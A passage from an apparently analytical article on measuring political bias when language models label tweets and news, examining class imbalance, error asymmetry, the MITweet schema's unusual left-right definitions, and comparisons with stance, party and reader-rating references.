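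Several MITweet facets are more lopsided than that. The same imaginary model would have a net lean of +0.18 on Justice Orientation, where 89% of the labels are Left, and −0.58 on Personal Right, where 88% are Right (our calculations). A researcher who compared these numbers directly might conclude that the model leaned right on justice and strongly left on rights.

For this reason, a study should publish the error rates for each class, which do not depend on the mix of classes. It can also calculate a balanced net lean by averaging the errors within each class, then averaging the three results. For the model in the example, this gives −0.20 in both samples.

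Balanced sampling has a similar effect. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compares how often models misjudged the reliability of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets. It draws 40 outlets from every combination of political orientation and reliability rating, and repeats the draw 10,000 times. The models still tended to misclassify right-leaning outlets as unreliable, so an uneven mix of outlets could not explain the result.

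However, balancing makes rare classes more influential. MITweet has only 18 Right labels on Church-State Relations, so one mistake among them changes that class's error rate by more than five percentage points.

Missing labels can affect the net lean as much as the mix of classes in the sample. If the model gives no usable label to a fifth of each class in a balanced sample, the missing tweets could contribute anything from −0.2 to +0.2 to the net lean, depending on what their labels would have been. At the refusal rate that Lin and colleagues encountered, missing labels could therefore create or erase a lean as large as the one in the example.

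Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a model can have a net lean near zero and still label tweets badly. A model that labels every tweet Center has a balanced net lean of zero. Lin and colleagues saw a similar result when they told GPT-3.5 to make sure its answers were unbiased. Their main measure of bias fell from 0.06 to 0.01, but the share of slanted articles that the model recognized as slanted also fell, from 15.4% to 6.7%.

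### Test leftward errors against rightward errors

An excess of leftward errors could be due to chance. The usual check is a binomial test, which assumes each error was equally likely to go left or right. In the balanced sample above, with 75 leftward and 30 rightward errors, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The 75 to 90 split in the sample with 400 Left tweets is unremarkable, since one at least as uneven would occur by chance about 28% of the time.

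The asymmetry of the errors is the number of rightward errors minus the number of leftward errors, divided by their sum. It ranges from −1, when all errors are leftward, to +1, when all are rightward. It is −0.43 in the first sample and +0.09 in the second.

The coin-toss assumption is fair only if the model had equal opportunities to err in both directions. Suppose a model mislabels 20% of Left tweets and 20% of Right tweets but labels every Center tweet correctly. On 400 Left and 100 Right tweets, it makes 80 rightward errors and 20 leftward ones. The test would show a highly significant rightward bias, even though the model is equally accurate on Left and Right tweets. Comparing the two reversal rates avoids this problem because each rate is a percentage of the tweets in its own class.

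Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, applied the binomial test to news articles. They asked four models to label each article left, center or right, without defining the terms. The table gives the asymmetry for each topic. An asterisk marks a result that would be unlikely by chance (p < 0.05).

| Model | Elections | Race and racism | Immigration | LGBT | Abortion |
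|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.23* | −0.52* | +0.03 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.20* | −0.49* | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.15* | −0.61* | −0.12* | −0.21* | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.48* | −0.09 | +0.23* | +0.27* | +0.20 |

All four models erred mostly rightward on elections, while three erred mostly leftward on race. No model had a significant asymmetry on abortion, but that topic had only 251 articles, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one. Articles about elections made up two-thirds of the total (our calculation), so an overall figure would have hidden these differences.

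The sizes of the asymmetries are harder to trust. Zhang and colleagues describe rightward errors as left or center articles labeled right, and leftward errors as right articles labeled left or center. This definition omits left articles labeled center and center articles labeled left. The paper's methods section also mentions removing the center articles. If the researchers used this definition and removed those articles, their count is skewed toward leftward errors. For example, a model might label 20% of the articles on each side center and put 5% on the opposite side. With 100 articles from each side, it would have 5 rightward and 25 leftward errors, an asymmetry of −0.67, even though it treats both sides the same.

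This may explain why Gemini has the most leftward figure on every topic even though Zhang and colleagues report that it mislabeled left-wing articles most often and right-wing articles least often. Gemini also answered "center" more often than the other models. Many of its mistakes were probably left-wing articles labeled center, which are rightward errors that the definition leaves out. Counting all errors might well have reversed Gemini's position relative to the other models.

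### A surplus of Left labels does not show that a model is left-wing

Even a correct count measures only where the model places texts, and researchers disagree about what that implies for its politics. Zhang and colleagues infer that Gemini is closer to the right because it recognized right-wing articles best and left-wing articles worst. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 also recognized right-wing articles better, and that it labeled left-wing articles as center more often than it did right-wing articles. They concluded that it leaned left, presumably reasoning that left-wing articles look normal to a left-wing reader.

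They turned this reasoning into two indices:

- first index = share of left articles labeled center − share of right articles labeled center
- second index = share of center articles labeled right − share of center articles labeled left

Neither index depends on the class mix. Lin and colleagues take positive values as a sign of left-leaning views. By that interpretation, the model in the worked example, with indices of −0.10 and −0.20, is right-wing because it places texts too far left. Hagendorff, by contrast, takes GPT-4's leftward ratings of news sources as evidence that models lean left.

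The disagreement has a long history in research on people. Psychologists call it assimilation when people judge a position to be closer to their own than it is, and contrast when they judge it to be further away. A left-wing reader who assimilates a moderate text and a right-wing reader who contrasts it will both place it too far left.

Ganzach (2024), in *In political judgment contrast is stronger than assimilation*, found both contrast and assimilation in surveys from the 13 American presidential elections between 1972 and 2020. Respondents placed themselves and the candidates on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Conservatives further to the right tended to place the Democratic candidate further to the left (a correlation of −0.258), and liberals further to the left tended to place the Republican candidate further to the right (−0.253). Assimilation of the candidate on the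 respondent's own side was weaker, with correlations of 0.116 and 0.107. Contrast also grew over the period, while assimilation did not.

These correlations are modest, and judging a famous candidate is very different from judging an anonymous tweet. An older experiment by Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif is closer to text annotation. They had 300 college students, about a third of them Black, sort 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans by how favorable they were. Sherif explains in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes* that students with strong views put a disproportionate number of statements at the extreme opposite to their own position. The statements they moved were mostly neutral ones, which would be labeled Center on a political scale.

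News coverage can have a similar effect. Nieman Lab describes a 1985 study in which pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers watched the same television reports, and each group thought the reports were biased against its side.

Judd, Kenny and Krosnick (1983), in *Judging the Positions of Political Candidates*, put assimilation and contrast into one equation:

- perceived position = actual position + k × (own position − actual position) + random error

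Here k is positive for assimilation, negative for contrast and zero for an accurate judge. The equation was meant for voters and candidates, but it can also be applied to tweets. The actual position of a Center tweet is 0, so its perceived position is, on average, k times the reader's own position. A left-wing reader at −1 with k = 0.3 and a right-wing reader at +1 with k = −0.3 would both place the tweet at −0.3. We can estimate this product from the labels on Center tweets, but we can't tell which reader produced it.

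Judd and colleagues discuss a third possibility, the perspective effect, in which people attach different meanings to the ends of a scale. Someone surrounded by radicals may reserve "left" for positions that others would call extreme, so two readers with identical politics can label the same text differently.

None of this shows that language models judge texts as people do, but models do learn from people's writing. In that writing, conservatives may call a moderate proposal left-wing and progressives may call it right-wing, so a model could pick up either usage. A model's label may also depend on more than the text. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), which uses GPT models to analyze news coverage, asked the models to explain their labels of political lean, and the explanations drew on outside context as well as the article.

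### Tests that could separate the explanations

One approach is to measure the models' own positions separately, on the same topics as the tweets. The classifier that Faulborn and colleagues used on free-text answers could do this. They trained it on 1,320 answers that one of them had labeled by hand, and checked it on others that two of them had labeled independently. A researcher could apply such a method to many models and compare each model's positions with how it labels Center tweets. If the models with more left-wing answers also place these tweets further left, that supports assimilation, whereas placing them further right supports contrast.

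This test requires comparing models with varied politics, which are hard to find because most instruction-trained models lean left. A questionnaire score near the center may not indicate moderate views. *Navigating the digital spectrum* points out that a model that answers randomly or always chooses the first option averages out to the center of the Political Compass when the researcher rotates the options.

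Another approach is to keep the tweets the same, tell one model to answer as a left-wing person and then as a right-wing person, and check whether its labels for the Center tweets change. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports a similar experiment on hate speech and on sentiment toward particular topics. The political roles had modest effects, which differed between tasks and datasets, and a role's place on the Political Compass did not predict the direction of the labeling errors in any simple way. The models also did not always adopt the assigned role, and most did not move in the authoritarian direction when told to be authoritarian and left-wing. Researchers should therefore use a questionnaire to check that the model has adopted the role before they interpret its labels. Even then, the experiment shows how the model imitates a partisan, which may differ from how it produces its usual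 answers.

The distribution of errors across classes also helps explain them. The model in the worked example makes its largest errors on Right tweets, which right-wing contrast explains poorly. In the equation above, a right-wing reader at +1 has no reason to move a Right tweet, because the tweet's position is the same as the reader's own. A left-wing reader who assimilates would pull the tweet to the left, but this explanation does not fit well either. In Ganzach's account, people assimilate positions near their own and push distant ones away, so a left-wing reader should find Right tweets easy to recognize. A model that labels a fifth of them Left may have misunderstood the tweets or be using a different definition of Left.

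To check for a perspective effect, the researcher can add examples that show where Left, Center and Right begin. If the shift disappears, the model was probably placing the boundaries differently from the annotators. Comparing pairs of tweets on the same subject also helps, because subtracting one score from the other cancels out a constant shift. For the same reason, *Media Bias Detector* treats differences between articles about one event as informative even where the individual labels may be biased. Comparing pairs works better with a seven-point scale than with three labels, since two tweets that both receive "Left" show no difference.

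## Test whether a left result on MITweet comes from the model or from the schema

A model that places MITweet's tweets too far left may have a left-wing bias. It may also be using "Left" and "Right" in their everyday American sense on facets where the schema defines them differently. Xia and colleagues found a strong left tendency in small open models and traced it to the models. They did not compare their results with the mix of labels in the dataset, which matters a good deal.

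### What the two models answered

Xia and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B three kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt contained instructions but no examples. The schema-aware prompt added descriptions of what Left, Center and Right mean on each facet, and the few-shot prompt included five labeled examples of each class.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
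| Qwen2.5 7B | Zero-shot | 44.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Schema-aware | 49.3 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Few-shot | 48.9 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Zero-shot | 47.0 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Schema-aware | 50.8 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Few-shot | 54.4 | 37.0 |

Xia and colleagues also charted Qwen's zero-shot answers against the reference labels. Qwen almost always answered Left, whether the reference label was Left, Center or Right.

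Before choosing a label, a model converts the tweet into a long list of numbers, and its output layer turns those numbers into a score for each possible answer. When the researchers plotted the numbers for two facets, the tweets fell roughly in order from Left through Center to Right. They inferred that the models can tell the classes apart, and that the left lean comes from the output layer rather than from everything inside the model. In their view, the output layer has a strong prior toward Left, meaning it prefers that answer regardless of what the tweet says.

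The plots would look much the same if the model used different definitions. The model could separate pacifist tweets from militarist ones perfectly and still label the pacifist ones Left. The plots also cover only "Globalization" and "Economy". These names probably refer to Diplomatic Strategy and Economic Orientation, where MITweet's definitions are fairly close to American usage.

A prior toward the word "Left" may also have a nonpolitical cause, since models can favor an answer because of its position in the list. Xia and colleagues do not report changing the order of the labels.

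### Always answering Left works about as well

A program that always answered Left would average 47.4% accuracy across the twelve facets (our calculation from the full dataset's counts). Both models scored slightly lower with the zero-shot prompt.

This comparison assumes that Xia and colleagues averaged accuracy over facets. They do not state this, but the 62.5% accuracy they list for BERTweet suggests it, because it is the facet average that Liu and colleagues published for a different model, BERT. If they pooled all the labels instead, the program's accuracy would be 48.7%, still above both models.

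The program would average only 19.9% on macro-F1 (our calculation). Both models scored about 37%, so they must have recognized some Center or Right tweets. For Qwen, this is hard to reconcile with the chart, because a model that answered Left almost every time would score much closer to 20%. The chart may cover only some of the twelve facets, so it would be risky to treat it as a description of Qwen's answers on all of them.

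### Llama's two worst facets

Xia and colleagues list five facets on which Llama did especially badly with the zero-shot prompt. Its macro-F1 was 0.073 on Personal Right, 0.14 on Military Force, 0.32 on Church-State Relations, 0.34 on State Structure and 0.48 on Diplomatic Strategy.

The first two facets are where MITweet departs most from American usage, and they supply 71% of all the Right labels. The score on Personal Right implies that Llama correctly labeled at most about 14% of the Right tweets on that facet (our calculation, assuming that the tested tweets had the same mix of labels as the full dataset). We would expect this if Llama classified a demand for abortion rights as left-wing.

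However, a prior toward Left would produce the same two worst facets, because Right labels make up 88% of Personal Right and 62% of Military Force, the highest shares in the dataset.

The Political Regime facet could help decide between the explanations. It has the next-highest share of Right labels, at 53%, but its definitions (socialism is Left and capitalism is Right) match American usage. It is not on the list of facets where Llama scored badly, which suggests that Llama could recognize Right tweets when the definitions were familiar. This is weak evidence, because the facet has only 112 labels and the list may be incomplete. If the five scores on the list were Llama's lowest, the average over all twelve facets would be at least 0.396, but the published average is 0.374.

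Reversed definitions cannot fully explain Llama's low score on Personal Right. A reader who swapped Left and Right but recognized every Center tweet would have a macro-F1 of 0.33, far above Llama's 0.073. So Llama must also have mislabeled most of the Center tweets or labeled many other tweets Center.

### Recompute the reference labels under American usage

One way to estimate the schema's influence is to swap Left and Right in the disputed reference labels and leave Center unchanged. The table shows our calculations for two versions. Its last three columns give the results for a hypothetical reader who agrees perfectly with that row's labels but is scored against the published ones.

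| Reference labels | Left | Right | Reader's accuracy | Reader's net lean | Right-to-Left reversal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As published | 48.7% | 34.8% | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Personal Right flipped for abortion and women's rights tweets only | 62.7% | 20.8% | 85.3% | −0.28 | 41% |
| Personal Right and Military Force flipped throughout | 71.7% | 11.8% | 73.5% | −0.46 | 71% |

The reader in the last row makes no mistakes by this version of American usage, yet appears to turn 71% of Right labels into Left and only 3.6% of Left labels into Right. A researcher who saw these two rates without knowing the schema would probably conclude that the reader was strongly biased to the left.

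Both flips are open to objection. Flipping Personal Right for abortion and women's rights tweets assumes that their writers use individual rights to support left-wing demands. Most probably do, but opponents of abortion also use the language of rights to defend the unborn. If MITweet labels such a tweet Right on Personal Right, the label already matches American usage, and flipping it would introduce an error.

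The limited flip also leaves 653 Right labels on Personal Right unchanged. They include 148 from tweets about Black Lives Matter, many of which Americans would call left-wing. Flipping every label on the facet would correct many of those, but it would also flip 39 labels from tweets about Covid-19 and 29 from tweets about mass shootings. In the United States, people who appeal to individual rights on these two subjects are often conservatives who oppose vaccine mandates or gun control.

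Military Force is harder still, because 1,069 of its 1,130 Right labels come from tweets about the war in Ukraine. Americans usually associate pacifism with the left, but most opposition in Congress to arming Ukraine in 2022 came from Republicans. An American reader could therefore place a tweet against military aid on the right, as MITweet does. Many other tweets presumably just condemned the invasion, as people in both parties did.

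A broader objection is that Liu and colleagues wrote a schema with its own definitions, and a model given those definitions should follow them even if Americans would not. The flipped labels help estimate how much the choice of definitions could matter, but they are not a corrected version of MITweet.

### Look at the Left tweets on the disputed facets

If a model scores better against the flipped labels, that does not prove that the schema caused the left result. The program that always answers Left would also improve, from 48.7% to 71.7% with both facets flipped throughout, even though it has no definitions.

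The tweets whose published label is Left are more informative. On Military Force, the possible explanations predict different answers:

| Model's behavior | Tweet favoring military force (reference: Left) | Tweet opposing all violence between countries (reference: Right) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows MITweet's definitions | Left | Right |
| Uses American meanings | Right | Left |
| Prefers the answer Left | Left | Left |

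MITweet has 132 Left labels on Military Force and 171 on Personal Right, which is enough to see a large difference. If a model labels most of these tweets Right, it is probably using the American meanings of left and right. If it labels both these and the Right tweets Left, it probably has a prior toward Left.

Xia and colleagues do not publish these rates, but two of their examples suggest a prior. With the zero-shot prompt, a model answered Left for both the statement about military action and the national interest and the statement "Stronger border control is the only way to restore order." A model that used American meanings would have labeled both Right. However, the researchers chose these examples to illustrate their correction method, so the examples may not be typical of the models' errors.

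### Adding the definitions to the prompt

If unfamiliar definitions caused the errors, explaining the definitions should reduce them. The schema-aware prompt raised accuracy by 4.3 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Llama, but it lowered macro-F1 by 4.4 points for both. The models must have become better at some common labels and worse at rarer ones. Xia and colleagues infer from this that the models kept relying on their prior.

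The improvement is too small for the definitions to have solved the problem on Personal Right. Answering Right for every tweet on that facet would have raised Llama's average accuracy by more than six points (our calculation), so Llama did not learn to do even this, unless large losses on other facets hid the gain. The result counts against the view that the schema alone explains the left tendency and that describing the schema is enough to remove it.

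But a model can receive a definition without using it. In their tests with swapped definitions, Mishra and colleagues included Llama 3 8B, the same model that Xia and colleagues used. They gave it 200 texts from each of three political datasets:

| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the label's original meaning |
|---|---:|---:|
| News reports about American protests | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 18.0% | 32.5% |
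| Sentences from party platforms | 7.0% | 31.5% |

The remaining answers matched neither or were invalid. The party platforms are the closest of the three to tweets, with a median length of 17 words, and Llama followed the new definitions least often there. The larger Llama 3.3 70B followed none of the new definitions on the platform sentences and kept the original meaning 49.5% of the time. But the task had 49 possible labels, which makes it much harder than choosing among three.

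Extra training did not reliably help either. Mishra and colleagues trained two models on labeled examples from the original datasets and then swapped the definitions again. Agreement with the original meanings rose by 4.6 to 29.4 points in all six comparisons, but agreement with the new definitions clearly rose in only one, by about two points.

He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, also found that models can score higher when given definitions without reliably following them. They asked four models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to classify what one political actor did to another in a news report. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised macro-F1 from 0.457 to 0.633. But when the researchers assigned the category names to different definitions, no prompting method achieved an F1 score above 0.191 against the new assignment.

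Part of that failure may come from the prompts, which still contained some of the original names. Even so, a model can score better with definitions in the prompt and still fail to follow them when they conflict with familiar names. A small gain from the schema-aware prompt on MITweet therefore does not mean that the models adopted the schema, and its small size does not rule out a conflict between the schema and American usage.

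It is also unclear whether the models received the right definitions. Xia and colleagues give "Migration" as an example of a MITweet facet, but the dataset has no such facet. They place an example about equal marriage rights under Cultural Value, but MITweet's definitions put same-sex marriage under Ethical Pursuit. They also treat Right as the correct label for supporting military action. If their prompt described militarism as Right, the models would have disagreed with the reference labels more often on Military Force.

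### What other models did on MITweet

*Encoding Hierarchical Schema via Concept Flow for Multifaceted Ideology Detection* is a useful comparison because it publishes the wording of its prompts. The prompts defined each label and asked the model for a brief analysis before its answer. The paper tested Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5, first without examples and then with three, each with a short analysis.

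Without examples, Llama 2 averaged 46.0% accuracy across facets and GPT-3.5 averaged 48.6%. All four models researchers have tested this way on MITweet were within about three points of the program that always answers Left, though they may still have chosen very different labels.

Examples made little difference to Llama 2, whose accuracy rose to 46.1%. GPT-3.5 improved to 58.4%, and its F1 score on Personal Right was 45.9%. That beat both the paper's own trained classifier, at 41.2%, and BERTweet, which scored 35.0% after training on thousands of MITweet labels. GPT-3.5 may have learned the unusual convention on this facet from the few examples it saw. The paper doesn't give zero-shot scores for each facet, so we can't measure how much the examples helped on Personal Right.

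On Military Force, GPT-3.5 scored 33.0%, while BERTweet scored 48.4%. The examples may have been less clear for that facet, or its labels may be harder to predict. MITweet's annotators also had their second-lowest agreement on that facet.

These results cover open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023. Nobody appears to have published MITweet results for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Those models may follow definitions better, so the left tendency Xia and colleagues found could be much smaller or absent in them.

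### Whether the facets share a left-right direction

Comparing facets can help show whether MITweet's Left label has a consistent meaning. If it does, a classifier trained to tell Left from Right on some facets should do better than chance on the others.

Chatterjee and Bauer (2026), in *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, tested this with RoBERTa, a small language model that they trained on MITweet's labels. When they split the data at random, so the training data covered every facet, the model reversed 33.1% of the Left and Right labels in the test data. They then withheld one group of facets at a time from training and tested the model on that group, until they had covered all twelve facets. The reversal rate rose to 62.3%.

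A model that chose between Left and Right at random would reverse 50% of the labels. RoBERTa reversed more than half on the new facets, which suggests that what it had learned about Left and Right often led it to the opposite label. Its F1 score was lowest on Personal Right, at 8.9%, followed by Ethical Pursuit at 15.6% and Military Force at 19.5%.

The labels on women's rights tweets show how this could happen. These tweets have 1,639 Left labels on Justice Orientation and 1,919 Right labels on Personal Right. Only 2,832 of the tweets have any political label, so at least 726 are Left on Justice Orientation and Right on Personal Right (our calculation). If a classifier learns from the Justice Orientation labels that demands for women's rights are Left, it will get many of the same tweets wrong on Personal Right.

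Class imbalance could also produce these errors. Without Personal Right, the other facets contain 8,161 Left labels and 2,853 Right ones. A classifier trained on them could learn to answer Left when in doubt, which would reverse 95% of the Left and Right labels on Personal Right. Without Justice Orientation, the other facets contain slightly more Right labels than Left. A classifier that answered Right by default would then reverse 96% of the Left and Right labels on Justice Orientation (our calculations). Training on equal numbers of Left, Center and Right labels from each facet would remove the imbalance. If the reversal rate stayed above 50%, conflicting definitions would be the better explanation.

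The 33.1% reversal rate on familiar facets also needs an explanation. Always choosing the more common side on each facet would reverse only 13.6% of the Left and Right labels (our calculation). RoBERTa's higher rate would make sense if its input left out the facet's name, because it would then have to give a tweet the same label on Justice Orientation and Personal Right. Chatterjee and Bauer mention adding the target's name in a separate stance task, but not adding the facet's name for MITweet.

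They also tested, in effect, whether the left-right divide in news coverage carries over to MITweet. Before training RoBERTa on the tweets, they trained it on 339,215 news articles so that its representations of articles from the same political side became more alike. On new facets, this reduced the reversal rate from 62.3% to 60.6%, a small change compared with the variation between runs. The F1 score on Personal Right fell from 8.9% to 8.3%. Training on the usual political divide apparently did not help RoBERTa much with MITweet's definitions, although a larger model might have benefited more.

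These experiments provide more evidence about the dataset than about chatbots. They make it doubtful that an average over all twelve facets measures a model's position on a single left-right scale, but they do not show that Qwen or Llama made its errors for the same reason as RoBERTa.

### Checks that could separate the schema from the model

The simplest check is to ask the model to label the schema's definitions. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) includes a similar test, in which a model receives a definition copied from the coding instructions and has to return the matching label. MITweet has 24 definitions of Left and Right, two for each facet. A researcher can present them first without the schema, to learn how the model normally uses the words, and then with the schema in the prompt. If the model still labels the definition of pacifism Left the second time, it has not adopted MITweet's meaning,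 and its labels for pacifist tweets are weak evidence of its politics.

The researcher can then replace the words "Left" and "Right". On Military Force, the model could choose between "militarism" and "pacifism", and the researcher would convert its answers back into MITweet's labels. If most of the left tendency disappears, the original words probably caused it. The researcher could also use neutral names such as "Label 1", as *Codebook LLMs* does to test whether a model can work from definitions alone. He et al.'s models performed much better with neutral names than with swapped ones, with F1 scores of 0.566 and 0.105 when the prompt included short definitions.

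Renaming the labels removes their American meanings, but it also removes any bias toward the word "Left", so a researcher needs another test to separate the two causes. The researcher could keep the original words and have the model label a blank text, or a tweet about the weather, on every facet. Neither input should give a political reason to choose Left. If the model still outputs Left, even when the prompt lists Right first, that supports a prior toward the word itself.

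The order of the definitions also needs checking. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the categories in their most detailed prompt, 21.2% of the answers changed. Accuracy only rose from 0.619 to 0.625, so it would not have revealed those changes on its own.

The most direct evidence about the model would come from facets that MITweet defines in ways reasonably close to American usage. Economic Orientation, Ethical Pursuit, Church-State Relations and Diplomatic Strategy fit this description, and together they have 1,120 Right labels. If a model changes many of these labels to Left but seldom changes Left to Right, and the difference remains after the researcher changes the names and order of the labels, then unfamiliar definitions are an unlikely cause.

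## Compare with tweets labelled in other ways

Trained annotators labelled MITweet's tweets using an unusual schema. Other researchers have compared models' output with crowd workers' stance labels, the tweet author's party, or ordinary readers' ratings on a slider. Each of these references avoids some of MITweet's problems but has its own limits in what it can show about a model's lean.

### Stance labels on abortion tweets

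TweetEval is a collection of older datasets for testing models on tweets. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Varun Kotte used its 280 tweets about abortion, which crowd workers labeled Against, Favor or None. Annotators don't need a theory of left and right to assign labels like these, because they only have to decide what the tweet's author thinks of abortion. The reference labels are 67.5% Against, 16.4% Favor and 16.1% None.

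Kotte tested three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and gave each of them four prompts. The table shows the percentage of tweets that the models labeled Against.

| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain instructions | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Reminder to be safe, fair and harmless | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| Model described as a labeling function | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
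| Brief reasoning before the answer | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 |

All twelve figures are too low by 13.6 to 42.5 percentage points. We calculate that Zephyr, given plain instructions, mislabeled at least 111 of the 189 Against tweets. Asking for brief reasoning helped Mistral but made Qwen worse.

The models mostly labelled these tweets None, which is a leftward error if Against counts as right and Favor as left. But the sample has four times as many Against tweets as Favor tweets, so even a model that treats both sides alike would make mostly leftward errors. Kotte doesn't publish how many Favor tweets the models labelled None, so we can't tell whether the errors reflect a political lean or caution about assigning a stance.

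The result may also be specific to abortion. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) reports relatively large biases on abortion, feminism, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Kotte warns that larger models may behave differently, although they won't necessarily be better. When Osman and colleagues studied models' own political stances, neither greater size nor instruction training made the models uniformly more consistent.

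### How errors cancel in a total

Kotte also had the models label 500 tweets as hateful or not. By the reference labels, 43.0% were hateful. With plain instructions, Zephyr also labeled 43.0% as hateful, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others.

The counts explain the match. The sample has 215 hateful tweets and 285 others. Zephyr missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 others, so the total stayed at 215 even though 136 labels were wrong (our calculations). In general:

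- estimated share = true share × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Zephyr's false positives and false negatives cancel out only when about 43% of the tweets are hateful. If its error rates stayed the same, it would label 28% of tweets as hateful in a collection where 10% were, and about 60% where 80% were (our calculations). A researcher using it to compare two online communities would therefore measure less than half of the real difference in their shares of hateful tweets.

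A model can label tweets more accurately and still give a worse overall estimate. When Zephyr reasoned briefly before answering, its miss rate fell to 20.2% and its false-alarm rate fell to about 22% (our calculation). But its misses and false alarms no longer cancelled out, and its estimate rose to 47.0%.

The other two models' errors did not happen to balance out. Mistral missed only 5.1% of the hateful tweets but flagged 60.4% of the rest, so it estimated that 75.2% of all the tweets were hateful. Zephyr's errors did not balance out on other tasks either. On offensive language, it missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and flagged only 3.1% of the others.

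Totals can mislead in this way, so Kotte recommends checking the error rates for each class on 50 to 100 labeled texts before using a model on a large collection.

### Whether accuracy depends on a text's political side

Stance labels can also show whether models recognize one side's texts better than the other's. *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee, 2024) tested this with eight models, including GPT-3.5, and four prompts, using news articles and two collections of tweets. One collection came from the 2016 SemEval competition and the other was about that year's US presidential election. TweetEval's abortion tweets also come from the SemEval collection.

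The researchers used a simple rule to sort the stances into left and right. For example, support for Trump counted as right-leaning, and support for legal abortion counted as left-leaning. This gave 2,606 right-leaning texts and 1,499 left-leaning ones.

It is unclear which side models recognized better, because the paper's text contradicts the column headings in its table of scores. The first two columns of figures below are our averages over all models and prompts, under the paper's headings. The last column gives the better-recognized side according to the paper's text.

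| Texts | F1 on left-leaning texts | F1 on right-leaning texts | Better side according to the text |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| News articles | 0.41 | 0.33 | Left |
| SemEval tweets | 0.71 | 0.47 | Right |
| Election tweets | 0.51 | 0.71 | Left |

Whichever version is correct, the two collections of tweets give opposite results. The gaps are 20 points or more, but by our calculation, averaging all three collections would reduce them to about four points.

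Ng and colleagues conclude that the differences come mainly from the data used for classification. The way they sorted the stances suggests a more specific explanation. In the SemEval tweets, every right-leaning stance is against something, such as feminism or legal abortion, and every left-leaning stance is in favor of something. A model that is better or worse at recognizing opposition than support will therefore appear to have a political bias. This is less of a problem with the election tweets because each side includes both support for one candidate and opposition to the other. Comparing the four groups separately (for and against Trump, for and against Clinton) would help distinguish the effect of politics from the effect of whether a tweet expresses support or opposition.

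The models also differed more than the overall result suggests. Ng and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between models in the size of the gap. But in six of eight combinations of tweet collection and prompt (our count), GPT-3.5 did better on the side where the models generally did worse.

One of the four prompts asked the model to consider a text's political lean before deciding its stance. That prompt did not reduce the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning texts.

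### The author's party as the reference

Törnberg used the author's party as the reference label for messages that politicians in 11 countries posted in the two months before an election. He sampled 250 messages from each of the two largest parties in most countries, and 100 from each in Sweden, New Zealand and Poland. He left out replies, messages with links and messages shorter than 100 characters. He instructed GPT-4 to choose one of the two parties, and to guess when a message contained too little information.

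GPT-4 scored higher than two conventional classifiers in all 11 countries, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. In the United States, the classifiers scored 79.2% and 80.8% after training on 10,000 messages, while GPT-4 scored 93.4% without any labeled examples. All three did worst in Sweden, where politicians rarely discuss politics on Twitter.

GPT-4 made too few errors on the American messages to favor either party by much. The 500 messages came equally from the two parties, and GPT-4 misclassified about 33 of them. Even if every error had favored the same party, GPT-4 would have assigned that party only 56.6% of the messages (our calculation). Törnberg reports that the actual split was within a few percentage points of even.

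However, the task had no neutral answer, so GPT-4 could not have drifted toward the middle as Kotte's models did. The two results therefore do not conflict.

The study used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, whose high score may be partly due to memorization. GPT-4's training data ran to September 2021, and the American messages date from the 2020 election campaign, so the model could have seen some of them in training, perhaps with their authors' names. Later studies have used newer tweets to rule this out, and have examined how far left or right a message is as well as which party it came from.

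### Readers' ratings on a slider

*Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2023) uses 900 tweets that members of the US Congress published after GPT-4's training data ended. Le Mens and Gallego recruited 597 Americans online to rate 30 tweets each on a slider from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right). The raters saw only the text, without the author's name or party, and could mark a tweet as having no political content. Le Mens and Gallego averaged about 20 ratings per tweet and dropped one tweet that nobody had placed on the scale.

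The researchers deliberately didn't define "left" and "right" for the raters, and they asked the models the same question. This avoids the conflict between MITweet's schema and American usage, because raters and models can both use the everyday meanings, but two raters may have different ideas of what "left" means. Even so, the average ratings were quite stable. The correlation between random halves of the ratings was 0.92, after adjusting for the smaller number of raters in each half.

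The table compares readers' average scores with those from three models and from BERT, a conventional classifier trained on about a million other tweets, each labelled with its author's party.

| Model | Tweets scored | Correlation, all tweets | Correlation, Democrats' tweets | Correlation, Republicans' tweets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 557 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 614 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
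| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 840 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| BERT trained on party | 899 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

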